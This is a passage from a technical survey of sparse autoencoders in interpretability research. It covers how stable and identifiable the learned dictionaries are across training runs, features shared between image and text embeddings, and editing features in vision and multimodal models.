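A number called the random seed sets an SAE's starting weights and usually the order in which it receives the activations during training, so two runs with different seeds can produce quite different dictionaries from the same network and data. The *stability* of a method is how closely the dictionaries from separate runs match.

Suppose two training runs on the same network differ only in their random seed, and only one yields a feature for barbers. That feature may still correspond to something in the network that the other run missed or split up differently, but on its own it is weak evidence that the network represents barbers along that direction. A feature that appears in every run is better evidence, though not proof, since every run could make the same mistake. For example, a strong sparsity penalty might merge the same two concepts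 each time.

Identifiability is a stronger property than stability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if any two runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to reach approximately the same dictionary and to give each activation approximately the same coefficients. Differences in the order or signs of the atoms don't count. Researchers can test for this property by comparing runs, because the definition doesn't depend on the network's true concepts, which nobody knows.

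### Matching atoms between runs

The numbering of atoms is arbitrary, so one first has to decide which atom in one run corresponds to which in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The stability score is the average similarity over the *m* pairs:

stability = [cos(d₁, d′₁) + cos(d₂, d′₂) + … + cos(dₘ, d′ₘ)] / m

where d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ in the other dictionary. Take two made-up dictionaries of three atoms each:

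- Run A: A1 = (1, 0, 0), A2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), A3 = (0, 0, 1)
- Run B: B1 = (0.96, 0.28, 0), B2 = (0.8, −0.6, 0), B3 = (0, 0, 1)

Their cosine similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pairing the most similar atoms first would match A3 with B3 and A1 with B1. That leaves A2 and B2, which are at right angles, so the average similarity is (1 + 0.96 + 0)/3 = 0.65. The Hungarian algorithm instead matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, which gives a stability of (0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.87.

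Similar atoms don't guarantee similar features, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore also uses a stricter test, which matches the encoder weights separately. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends removing a feature in one run and its partner in the other, and checking whether the network's output changes in the same way. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

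### Stable common features and unstable rare ones

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on the output vectors of SigLIP 2, using different seeds. The average stability between runs was only 0.16.

A feature's energy is its average coefficient over the dataset. The 512 features with the most energy had about 99% of the total and a stability of 0.92. The two stability figures imply that the other 3,584 features had an average similarity of at most about 0.05 to their partners. Random directions would match at least as well, so the low-energy part of the dictionary was essentially new in every run.

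The high-energy features also looked much the same when Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of images to text in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, not a stability score.

### Whether rare features can be dismissed

Energy is a good guide to which features matter for reconstruction, but it combines how often a feature fires with how strongly. A feature with a coefficient of 1 on one image in 10,000 has the same energy as one with a coefficient of 0.0001 on every image. The first could be a clear detector of something rare, while the second is probably noise. Papadimitriou and colleagues found coherent low-energy features for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, and they advise treating such features with caution rather than discarding them.

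This matters for safety because a harmful concept can be rare in the training data. Everyday photographs include few gunshot wounds, so a gunshot-wound feature would have low energy even in an SAE trained to find violent images. Restricting the analysis to the stable 512 features would probably exclude it.

Some evidence supports dismissing unstable features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared many runs across models, layers and dictionary sizes. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and responded mostly to rare surface patterns. But they found that unstable features reflect low-dimensional spaces that reappear across runs. For example, one run might learn the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).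 The stability is only 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane. Someone who wants to find or remove a rare concept may therefore do better with a group of related features than with a single feature.

Features can also be unstable for reasons other than rarity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well statistics from a single run predict which features will reappear in another. Scores based on how often a feature fires ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 61% of the time, compared with 87% for a combination of six statistics and 50% for guessing. Stability also depended heavily on training settings. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token, but almost none were when 256 were active. With 64 or 128 active, stability rose with the amount of training data, so some rare features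 may be unstable only because the SAE had too few examples of them.

### Archetypal SAEs

As one remedy, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes confining the atoms to the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of real activations. The 32,000-atom dictionary of DINOv2 comes from an SAE of this type.

Learning a weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations would be infeasible, so Fel and colleagues first reduced the data to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. If **C** is the table of centres, the dictionary is

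D = WC + Λ

where each row of **W** holds the weights for one atom. The term **Λ** lets an atom move a small, limited distance away from its weighted average. This relaxed version reconstructs activations about as well as TopK does. The results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2 included:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance of atoms from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
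| ReLU with L1 penalty | 84% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 90% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 | 0.06 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of around 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts survive a new run and the rest are new. The average alone doesn't show this, because it would be the same if every atom had turned by about 60 degrees.

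They also compared the atoms with the directions that a classifier's final layer uses for its classes. For a vision transformer with 32,000 atoms, the closest atom to each class direction had an average similarity of 0.29 with TopK and 0.50 with the relaxed archetypal SAE. In a second test, they made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own feature. Accuracy on DINOv2 rose from 81% to 94%. The gain is larger than it sounds because a feature that never fired would already be right 56% to 80% of the time, since each collage used only four of 9 to 20 possible objects.

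### The objection to archetypal stability

In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung argued that the stability of archetypal SAEs comes from how training starts and how researchers measure similarity. They distinguish stability from *stabilization*, in which runs that start from different dictionaries move towards the same one. Training twice with the same seed gives perfect stability, so only stabilization shows that the data determine the result.

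In the published implementation, each atom of an archetypal SAE starts at one of the k-means centres, and every run uses the same centres. The dictionaries are therefore identical before training begins, although the encoders differ. The TopK SAEs in the comparison start from different random dictionaries, which can match only if they converge during training.

Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the starting point from that of the convex hull. They used DINOv2 patch tokens from photographs of rabbits and measured the distance between two runs as 1 minus the stability score:

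| SAE | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary TopK SAE initialised from the k-means centres was more stable than the archetypal SAE and had better reconstruction. The convex hull constraint was therefore unnecessary for stability here, and reduced it. The same was true on Pythia-160M, a small language model.

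They also trained archetypal SAEs from random starting dictionaries, though only on Pythia. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to the nearest atom in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. It ended at 0.17 for the unconstrained TopK SAEs, so the archetypal runs converged more slowly.

The measurement objection is that cosine similarities are inflated when all the activations lie far from zero in the same direction. The atoms (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. Centring DINOv2's activations in this way reduced the average similarity between their k-means centres from 0.30 to about zero. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized the activations, which would solve the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the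 public code. If the published scores came from the same code, they are somewhat too high. However, an average similarity of 0.30 between unrelated centres can't by itself produce a stability of 0.93. The shared starting point is the more serious objection, and the results in the table already include centring.

Brzozowski and Chung's vision experiment covers one class of images, and they did not try other settings, so the convex hull might help elsewhere. They also don't dispute that archetypal atoms stay close to real activations, or the results on class directions and collages. But neither paper tests whether a k-means start alone would improve those results too. For now, the repeatability of archetypal dictionaries, including the 32,000-atom dictionary of DINOv2, helps researchers refer to the same features, but it isn't evidence that the features belong to the network.

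### Identifiable SAEs

Two runs can learn the same dictionary but assign different coefficients to the same activation. Suppose both learn the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and the activation is (1, 1). One encoder could use the first two atoms with coefficients of 1 each, and the other could use the last two with about 0.75 each. Both codes reconstruct the activation with two active features but share none. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist for every number of active features from two upwards.

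The identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes TopK in two ways. It allows negative coefficients, so one atom can replace a pair of opposite ones. It also penalizes overlap among the 2*k* atoms with the largest values for each activation, which pushes them towards right angles and makes them harder to substitute for one another. A further variant replaces the one-pass encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

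The results on DINOv2 patch tokens, with 4,096 atoms and *k* = 40, were:

| SAE | Stability of the dictionary | Overlap of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| With overlap penalty as well (iSAE) | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

The overlap is the number of matched features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For TopK, an overlap of 0.519 means that about 27 of the 40 features active for a typical token are the same in both runs. The number is about 30 for the iSAE and 21 for the five-step encoder.

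On artificial data with randomly chosen concept directions, the five-step encoder had reached an overlap of 0.997, almost perfect agreement, compared with 0.113 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution on real activations. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, aren't sums of a few fixed directions.

They also prove that dictionaries and codes are nearly identifiable if the reconstruction error is low, concepts occur in varied enough combinations, and atoms overlap little, whether they are used for the same activation or different ones. While checking the proof with the software Lean, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it. The guarantee becomes exact only as the error approaches zero, but these SAEs left about a fifth of the squared length of DINOv2's activations unexplained.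 The overlap penalty adds almost nothing to the training time, and the five-step encoder adds 10% to 15%.

### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder altogether. They argue that it produces inaccurate coefficients, which then distort the dictionary during training. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), returns to classical sparse coding and repeats four steps:

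1. Hold the dictionary fixed and search for the best coefficients for each activation, with an L1 penalty. The search takes 30 iterations.
2. Keep the atoms this selects, but recompute their coefficients without the penalty to undo the shrinkage.
3. Find pairs of very similar atoms that are active on the same activation, and add a penalty for their similarity.
4. Hold the coefficients fixed and update the dictionary.

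Artificial data supported the argument about coefficients, but only where the dictionary was already good. With 3,072 known directions, searching for coefficients with a trained ReLU SAE's own dictionary raised their correlation with the true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the SAE had learned a poor dictionary, and the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. ConSDL recovered both the directions and the coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. Across methods and settings, more stable dictionaries were also closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90 between stability and closeness. This is the best available evidence for using stability to judge a dictionary when the true directions are unknown.

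Stability scores from different papers are hard to compare. TopK on DINOv2 scored 0.54 in Fel and colleagues' experiments and 0.84 in those of Nelson and colleagues, who used different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures. Choi and colleagues compared the methods under matched conditions, with new starting weights and a new data order for each seed. For dictionaries of 12,288 atoms on CLIP, with about 128 active features per token, the results were:

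| Method | Stability | Training time per token (microseconds) | Encoding time per token (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 1.68 | 0.23 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 6.15 | 29.01 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 8.77 | 8.04 |

ConSDL was the most stable, but it took about ten times as long to train as TopK and 23 times as long to encode a token, excluding the time to run CLIP. The iSAE achieved more than half of ConSDL's stability gain over TopK with no extra computation. On DINOv2, averaged over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, ConSDL's dictionaries were only 1.6% more stable than those of the best competing method, though its coefficients were 14% more consistent.

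Duplicate atoms can inflate the stability score, because an atom with many near-copies is easily matched to an atom in another run. Without the similarity penalty, ConSDL scored 0.85 on CLIP, but 45% of its atoms were near-duplicates. Removing the duplicates lowered the score to 0.78. With the penalty, ConSDL also scored 0.78 and had one duplicate on average.

On CLIP, ConSDL learned about 9,000 atoms whose average similarity to their partners was above 0.7, compared with 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. The extra stable features seem to be narrower. A small ConSDL dictionary had one feature for golden retrievers, while a large one had six, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles.

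More stable features weren't always better at detecting concepts. Choi and colleagues tested how well the best single feature identified image classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On CLIP, ConSDL scored 0.52, TopK 0.46 and the iSAE 0.24. The test ignored the sign of the coefficient, which put the iSAE at a disadvantage because one of its features can stand for two opposite concepts. When the test used the best five features on DINOv2, ConSDL scored 0.50 and TopK 0.53.

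Choi and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of the comparison because they could not get them to train reliably in their setup. They tested only small networks, with 768 numbers per activation, and left open whether the gains would carry over to models with billions of parameters.

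## Features shared between images and text

A feature can be shared between images and text in two senses. It may fire both on photographs of surfboards and on captions that mention them. Or its direction may represent surfboards in both image and text activations, even if the feature fires on only one of the two. A feature can be shared in one sense but not the other because an SAE's encoder determines when the feature fires, while the decoder holds its direction.

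The evidence comes from three settings:

- For CLIP and similar models, researchers train an SAE on the vectors of both images and captions and check which features fire on both.
- In a multimodal language model, an SAE trained on image activations finds visual features, which may or may not match anything the model uses for words.
- An SAE trained only on text tokens can also encode image tokens. It has no image-only features, so it can reveal that a text feature responds to pictures, but not what else the image tokens contain.

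### The modality gap and the modality split

CLIP's training brings the vectors for an image and its caption closer together but doesn't make them coincide. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that in CLIP and SigLIP, two images or two captions are on average more similar than an image and a caption. The image vectors lie in one narrow cone and the text vectors in another, a separation called the modality gap. The gap can persist because CLIP's training only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, and other images can be closer still.

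The modality split is a related pattern in the dictionary, where images and captions activate separate features for the same concept. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure it with the modality score:

modality score = average coefficient on images / (average on images + average on captions)

A feature that averages 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. A feature that fires only on images scores 1, and one that fires only on captions scores 0.

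In BatchTopK SAEs trained on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, the features' modality scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group near 0.5. Weighting each feature by its energy, or average coefficient, made the pattern much stronger, with almost all the energy in features that fire on only one modality.

A feature that fired on pictures of dogs and captions about tax law could score near 0.5 without representing a shared concept. A feature with a score of 1 isn't necessarily purely visual, either. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested how well each feature's direction separates images from captions. Many high-energy directions separated them almost perfectly, but a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, even though most features fire on only one modality.

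Their explanation is that sparsity can turn a small difference in a feature's value into the difference between firing and not firing. Suppose a dog feature's value before TopK is 0.50 for pictures of dogs, 0.45 for captions about dogs, and anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for everything else. This value poorly predicts whether an input is an image. But if TopK keeps only values above 0.47, the feature fires on every dog picture and no dog caption, so its modality score is 1. This explanation can't account for the high-energy features whose directions do separate the modalities.

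### Bridges between separate features

If images and captions activate different features, the similarity between a picture and its caption must come from pairs of features. The Bridge Score measures how much each pair contributes:

bridge(i, j) = average of (zᵢ on an image × zⱼ on its caption) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

For example, a dataset might have four image-caption pairs, only one of which is about surfing. An image feature for surfboards has a coefficient of 0.8 on that image, and a text feature for surfing has a coefficient of 0.5 on its caption. Both are zero elsewhere, so the average product of their coefficients is (0.8 × 0.5)/4 = 0.1. Multiplying this by the cosine similarity of their atoms, 0.6, gives a Bridge Score of 0.06. A text feature with a coefficient of 0.5 on every caption would have the same average product with the surfboard feature, but if the cosine similarity of their atoms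 were 0.05, the score would be only 0.005.

Apart from the constant offset, the scores of all pairs add up to the average dot product between a reconstructed image and its reconstructed caption, so each score is one pair's contribution to the alignment between images and captions. The links are often many-to-many. For example, a visual feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of related caption features. A drawback is that the score tends to be higher for features that fire often, because it uses the average product of the coefficients and not their correlation.

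### Pushing pairs onto the same features

When images and text activate different features, someone who wants to find pictures of surfboards by editing a text feature needs to know which image features correspond to it. Several groups have therefore tried to train dictionaries in which an image and its caption activate the same features.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute the split largely to the training loss, which rewards reconstruction but not shared features. They add a penalty for each image-caption pair, where *z* is the image's code and *w* the caption's:

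√(z₁² + w₁²) + √(z₂² + w₂²) + … + √(zₘ² + wₘ²)

If the image activates feature 1 and the caption activates feature 2, each with a coefficient of 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate feature 1, it is √2, or about 1.41. During training, the method also hides a random subset of features from both codes, so TopK selects from the same remaining features for the image and the caption. Images and captions have separate constant offsets, which can absorb the difference between the average image and the average caption.

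To test the result, they classified images by comparing an image's sparse code with the codes of the class names. In a completely split dictionary, every such similarity would be zero. The accuracies were:

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK codes | 66% | 42% | 30% |
| Group-sparse codes | 81% | 53% | 35% |
| Group-sparse codes with masking | 84% | 55% | 37% |
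| Original CLIP vectors | 92% | 69% | 69% |

The group-sparse codes retain more of the alignment, but on ImageNet they still lose almost half of CLIP's accuracy. The method also worked on CLAP, a model that puts sound and text in one space. Accuracy on music genres rose from 38% to 67% with masking, close to the 71% of the original vectors.

Shared features are also easier to name. Researchers often name each atom after the word whose CLIP text vector is most similar to it, but this is unreliable for an atom that only images activate. Kaushik and colleagues used such names to explain a classifier of blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. The leading concepts included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron" with an ordinary SAE, whereas most of them referred to blonde women or girls with the group-sparse SAE. The latter names also suggested that the classifier relied on gender.

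They also prove that whenever a split dictionary exists for aligned pairs, there is another dictionary in which the codes of every pair overlap. This dictionary needs only one more active feature per input, but it also needs one more atom for every pair in the data, so a dataset of three million pairs would need three million extra atoms. The theorem shows that a split can be avoided, but not that a dictionary of practical size can avoid it.

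### Matching pursuit and equal energy

Matching pursuit, which picks one atom at a time and subtracts it before picking the next, reduces the split without using pairs. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, standard SAEs trained on CLIP vectors of COCO images and captions had modality scores concentrated at the two extremes. The scores of MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit, were spread much more evenly, with many in the middle. The hypothesized reason is that the first steps remove whatever is specific to images or text, leaving mostly shared content. The modality score doesn't measure whether the features in the middle respond to the same concept in both modalities.

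In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) add to MP-SAE the assumption that a concept shared between images and captions should have the same energy in both, where energy now means the average *squared* coefficient. They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption. Their training penalty is stricter, because it encourages an image and its own caption to have similar codes. Identical codes have equal energy, but a feature could also have equal energy if it fired equally strongly on pictures of dogs and captions about cats.

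On artificial data where shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, the penalty raised the accuracy of identifying when each concept was present from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty, so the penalty didn't create false shared features.

They then trained both versions on six image-text encoders and measured, among other things, the ratio of the alignment carried by features that fire on both modalities to the alignment carried by features that fire on only one. The penalty raised this ratio from 0.33 to 4.2 for a small CLIP model and from 0.71 to 1.5 for SigLIP 2. Only the small CLIP model's ratio rose more than tenfold, although they describe the increase as more than tenfold across models. For the other five, it rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9. Plain MP-SAE's modality scores may be more even, but its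 ratio of 0.33 on the small CLIP model means that single-modality features still carried most of the alignment there.

Deleting all the single-modality features and decoding the rest is a more direct test, and it nearly closed the modality gap. An older method, which shifts the image and caption embeddings so that their averages match, left the two groups clearly separated, so the gap is more than a constant offset. Deleting the features barely affected retrieval (finding the right caption for an image, or the reverse) in five of the six models, but recall fell by 0.125 in the small CLIP model. Dhimoïla and colleagues' conclusion that shared features account for the entire alignment is therefore too strong for that model.

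The shared features are useful for editing vectors. For example, someone who has a picture of a ruby and wants one of a sapphire can add the text vector for "is not red but blue" to the picture's vector. The sum usually lies far from the vectors of real images because it also includes text-specific features. Adding only the text's shared features keeps the result closer to real image vectors in all six models. These tests use the SAE's reconstructions, which explain 74% to 89% of the variance, so the unexplained part could contain more shared or single-modality structure.

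### Different directions for the same concept

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that a shared concept has the same direction in images and text. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions, then looked for pairs of features that tended to fire together on matching images and captions. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their atoms was 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Across four models, even pairs with correlations above 0.8 usually pointed in noticeably different directions.

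Some of the difference could come from training the SAEs separately. Choi and colleagues found an average similarity of only 0.56 between two TopK dictionaries trained on the same CLIP activations. Highly correlated pairs are probably common features, which tend to be more stable. A fair baseline would be two SAEs both trained on images and matched in the same way.

If the directions differ, a dictionary with enough atoms reconstructs best by keeping them separate. Merging two atoms with cosine similarity ρ into one halfway between them loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of each atom's squared length. For baseball, where ρ = 0.58, the loss is 21%. Lee and colleagues prove that the group-sparse penalty and a version of the Iso-Energy penalty both cause such a merger when their weight is high enough. With too few atoms, the SAE merges whichever directions are close, even if they belong to different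 concepts.

They therefore keep the two SAEs separate. After training, the Hungarian algorithm pairs each image feature with a text feature so that the total correlation over matching inputs is as high as possible. The text features are then renumbered, and their directions stay as they are. With the same total number of parameters, the results on CLIP were:

| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Correct caption ranked first | Correct image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
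|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One SAE with Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching more than doubled the retrieval scores and did not worsen reconstruction, though the group-sparse SAE was slightly better on ImageNet. Without matching, the two separate SAEs scored almost zero, as expected, since each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily.

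The comparison omits the obvious alternative of training one SAE and then matching its image-only features to its text-only features. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from the matching and not from the separate dictionaries. The Iso-Energy penalty row also isn't a test of the full method of Dhimoïla and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues applied the penalty to a TopK SAE instead of MP-SAE.

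### Where the diagnoses conflict

The remedies imply different causes for the gap between images and text. Kaushik and colleagues mainly blame the training loss, while Lee and colleagues blame the model's own geometry. Dhimoïla and colleagues hold that shared concepts have shared directions and that a few strong single-modality features account for the gap.

A small made-up example fits all three accounts. Let (1, 0) be the direction for baseball, (0, 1) a direction present in every image, and (0, −1) one present in every caption. A photograph of baseball has the activation (1, 0.5), and its caption has (1, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, close to the value measured for the baseball features in CLIP. Two dictionaries reconstruct both exactly:

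- The split dictionary has one atom for baseball in images and another for baseball in captions. Only one is active at a time.
- The shared dictionary has one atom for baseball, one for images and one for captions. Two are active at a time.

The split dictionary is sparser, so an ordinary SAE with enough atoms will learn it. But it needs 2,000 atoms for 1,000 concepts, while the shared dictionary needs 1,002. The shared dictionary is only slightly less sparse, since a picture with ten concepts uses 11 of its features instead of ten.

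The trade-off that Lee and colleagues prove doesn't apply to the shared dictionary, because their proofs allow only one active feature per input. They also assume that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, so any gap between the two has to come from different directions. But real captions omit most of what is in a picture, and Dhimoïla and colleagues found image-only features for things like badly cropped photographs, which a caption would rarely mention.

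Subtracting each concept's text direction from its image direction could decide between the accounts. If the differences for baseball, policemen and surfboards all lie along a few common directions, the shared dictionary is the better description. If the differences are unrelated, the concepts have separate directions in images and text.

### Text features that respond to pictures

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text, and then ran the model on images. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on photographs of the bridge as well as on written references to it, even though the SAE had never been trained on images. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure also responded to relevant images.

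The bridge feature also responds to text about the bridge in different languages. On the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge, it had the highest average activation of any feature in every language shown, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. Raising it to ten times its maximum activation made the model describe itself as the bridge.

These examples were chosen because they are easy to interpret, and Templeton and colleagues don't estimate how many text features respond correctly to images. The examples are still good evidence that images and text share a direction for at least some concepts. The middle layers of a multimodal language model apply the same weights to image and text tokens, which favors representing a bridge the same way for both. CLIP's image and text encoders, by contrast, are separate networks connected only at their outputs.

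### Training image tokens to fit a text dictionary

Text features fit image tokens better in some models than in others. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models built on the LLaVA design, in which a small network called a projector converts an image encoder's tokens into vectors that a language model can read. In two Gemma 2 models, an SAE trained on text reconstructed image tokens badly in the early layers and used far more features for them than for text. This difference disappeared only near the final layers, which agrees with earlier work by Venhoff and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference persisted through all the layers.

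Their method, VISTA, changes the model so that the existing text features apply. It keeps the image encoder, language model and SAE fixed, and trains only the projector, with the loss

loss = error in predicting the text + error of the text SAE in reconstructing the image tokens

With this loss, image tokens resembled text tokens from the first layer in all the language models tested. To check whether the features made sense, the researchers took the descriptions of the three strongest features in each layer and asked a language model whether at least one described something in the picture. With DINOv2 as the encoder and the smaller Gemma, the average share of matches was roughly three times as high with the loss as without it. Requiring only one correct description out of three is lenient, but the same standard was used in both cases.

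A feature can correctly describe an object in an image but activate most strongly in the wrong place. For features that describe an object, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token with the highest activation lay inside the object's bounding box. With the smaller Gemma, it did 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for the encoder I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP. They attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which rewards a summary of the whole image rather than accurate information about each patch.

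As a causal test, they subtracted an object's text feature from the patches that showed the object, or added the feature of another object, and had the model describe the picture. A language model judged 100 images per condition, giving 0 for failure, 1 if the edit worked but introduced false details, and 2 for complete success. The average scores with the smaller Gemma were:

| Image encoder | Removing, ordinary projector | Removing, VISTA | Replacing, ordinary projector | Replacing, VISTA |
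|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The new loss made text features effective on images for DINOv2. It made the edits slightly less effective for CLIP, presumably because the edited patches often lacked the information about the object.

VISTA's model was trained to fit its features, so they are not evidence about how an ordinary multimodal model processes images. The low scores with an ordinary projector suggest that text directions are often the wrong ones to edit in an ordinary model. The training also slightly lowered benchmark scores for the smaller Gemma model but improved most of them for Llama. A text dictionary can describe only what has a text feature, so visual details that people rarely write about may activate a vaguer feature or none.

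### Grouping visual features into broader concepts

An SAE trained on image activations avoids that limit, but it produces thousands of unorganised visual features. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second SAE whose inputs are the atoms of the first. This is possible because an atom has the same number of dimensions as an activation. The second SAE can group features for trucks and jeeps, for example, under a broader feature for vehicles. Both SAEs train together, so the second also influences which atoms the first learns.

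They applied the method to Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA. For each feature in a group, they averaged the image embeddings, weighted by the feature's coefficients. The group's score was the cosine similarity between these averages. SAE++ had the highest mean score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On COCO with Qwen3-VL, it scored 0.98, compared with 0.46 for a Matryoshka SAE, the next best. On LLaVA with photographs of plants and animals, the lead was only 0.78 to 0.76.

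Very high scores are not necessarily good. With Qwen3-VL, the median group scored 1.00 on both COCO and ImageNet, which means that its features had practically the same average image. Features for trucks and jeeps, for example, should have similar but not identical averages. A group could score this high if its features are near-duplicates, or if they fire on so many images that their averages all approach the dataset average. Joint training may encourage duplicates, because similar atoms are easier for the second SAE to reconstruct. When Zhao and colleagues limited how much the two SAEs influenced each other, the mean score on ImageNet fell from 0.78 to 0.71 or 0.63, depending on the restriction.

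The groups do affect what the model writes. In Qwen3-VL, the researchers raised or lowered all the features in a group and had four language models judge whether the concept appeared in or disappeared from the description. They tested ten groups on 100 images each:

| Features changed | Concept inserted | Concept suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0% |
| Random features | 11.1% | 12.4% |
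| Matryoshka group | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single feature from SAE++ | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The best single feature produced most of the effect, and the whole group's advantage may come partly from a larger total change in the activation. In Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, the SAE's activations come from the vision part of the model, before they reach the language model. These features are therefore visual, and the experiment links them to words only through the text the model then generates.

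## Changing what a recognition model sees by editing features

The images that activate a feature most strongly show what makes it fire, but not whether the model's output depends on it. In the chainsaw example, the tree trunk was present in the activations but added nothing to the class score. These images also can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. If every strongly activating photograph shows a wing that is both blue and barred, the feature could represent either property.

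Editing the feature can test both. Researchers change its coefficient in an activation *h*, leave the other coefficients alone, and run the rest of the network on the result:

h′ = h + (new coefficient − old coefficient) · d

where *d* is the feature's atom. As in the colour example, this keeps the part of *h* that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the output changes as the feature's name predicts, and editing random features has no such effect, the model's output depends on that direction. A null result is harder to interpret because other features may carry the same information, as Sharma suspected in the aircraft classifier.

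### Suppressing blue feathers and sand

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for testing features by editing them. The user selects part of an image, sees which features are most active there and which other images activate them, and then lowers or raises one feature's activation. In a photograph that a CLIP-based classifier labelled "blue jay", selecting the wing showed a feature for blue feathers. Suppressing that feature changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

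In a second example, a linear classifier labelled each patch of an image from its DINOv2 activation. Suppressing a sand feature throughout the image changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other patches stayed much the same. Stevens and colleagues conclude that the features are functionally independent. But if the sand feature was already at zero on the other patches, suppressing it there changed nothing, so the result may mostly reflect where the feature fires. Adding the sand feature to patches of grass and checking what else changed would be a harder test. The paper gives examples but no success rate over many features, and someone still has to find each feature by hand.

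### The features a class depends on

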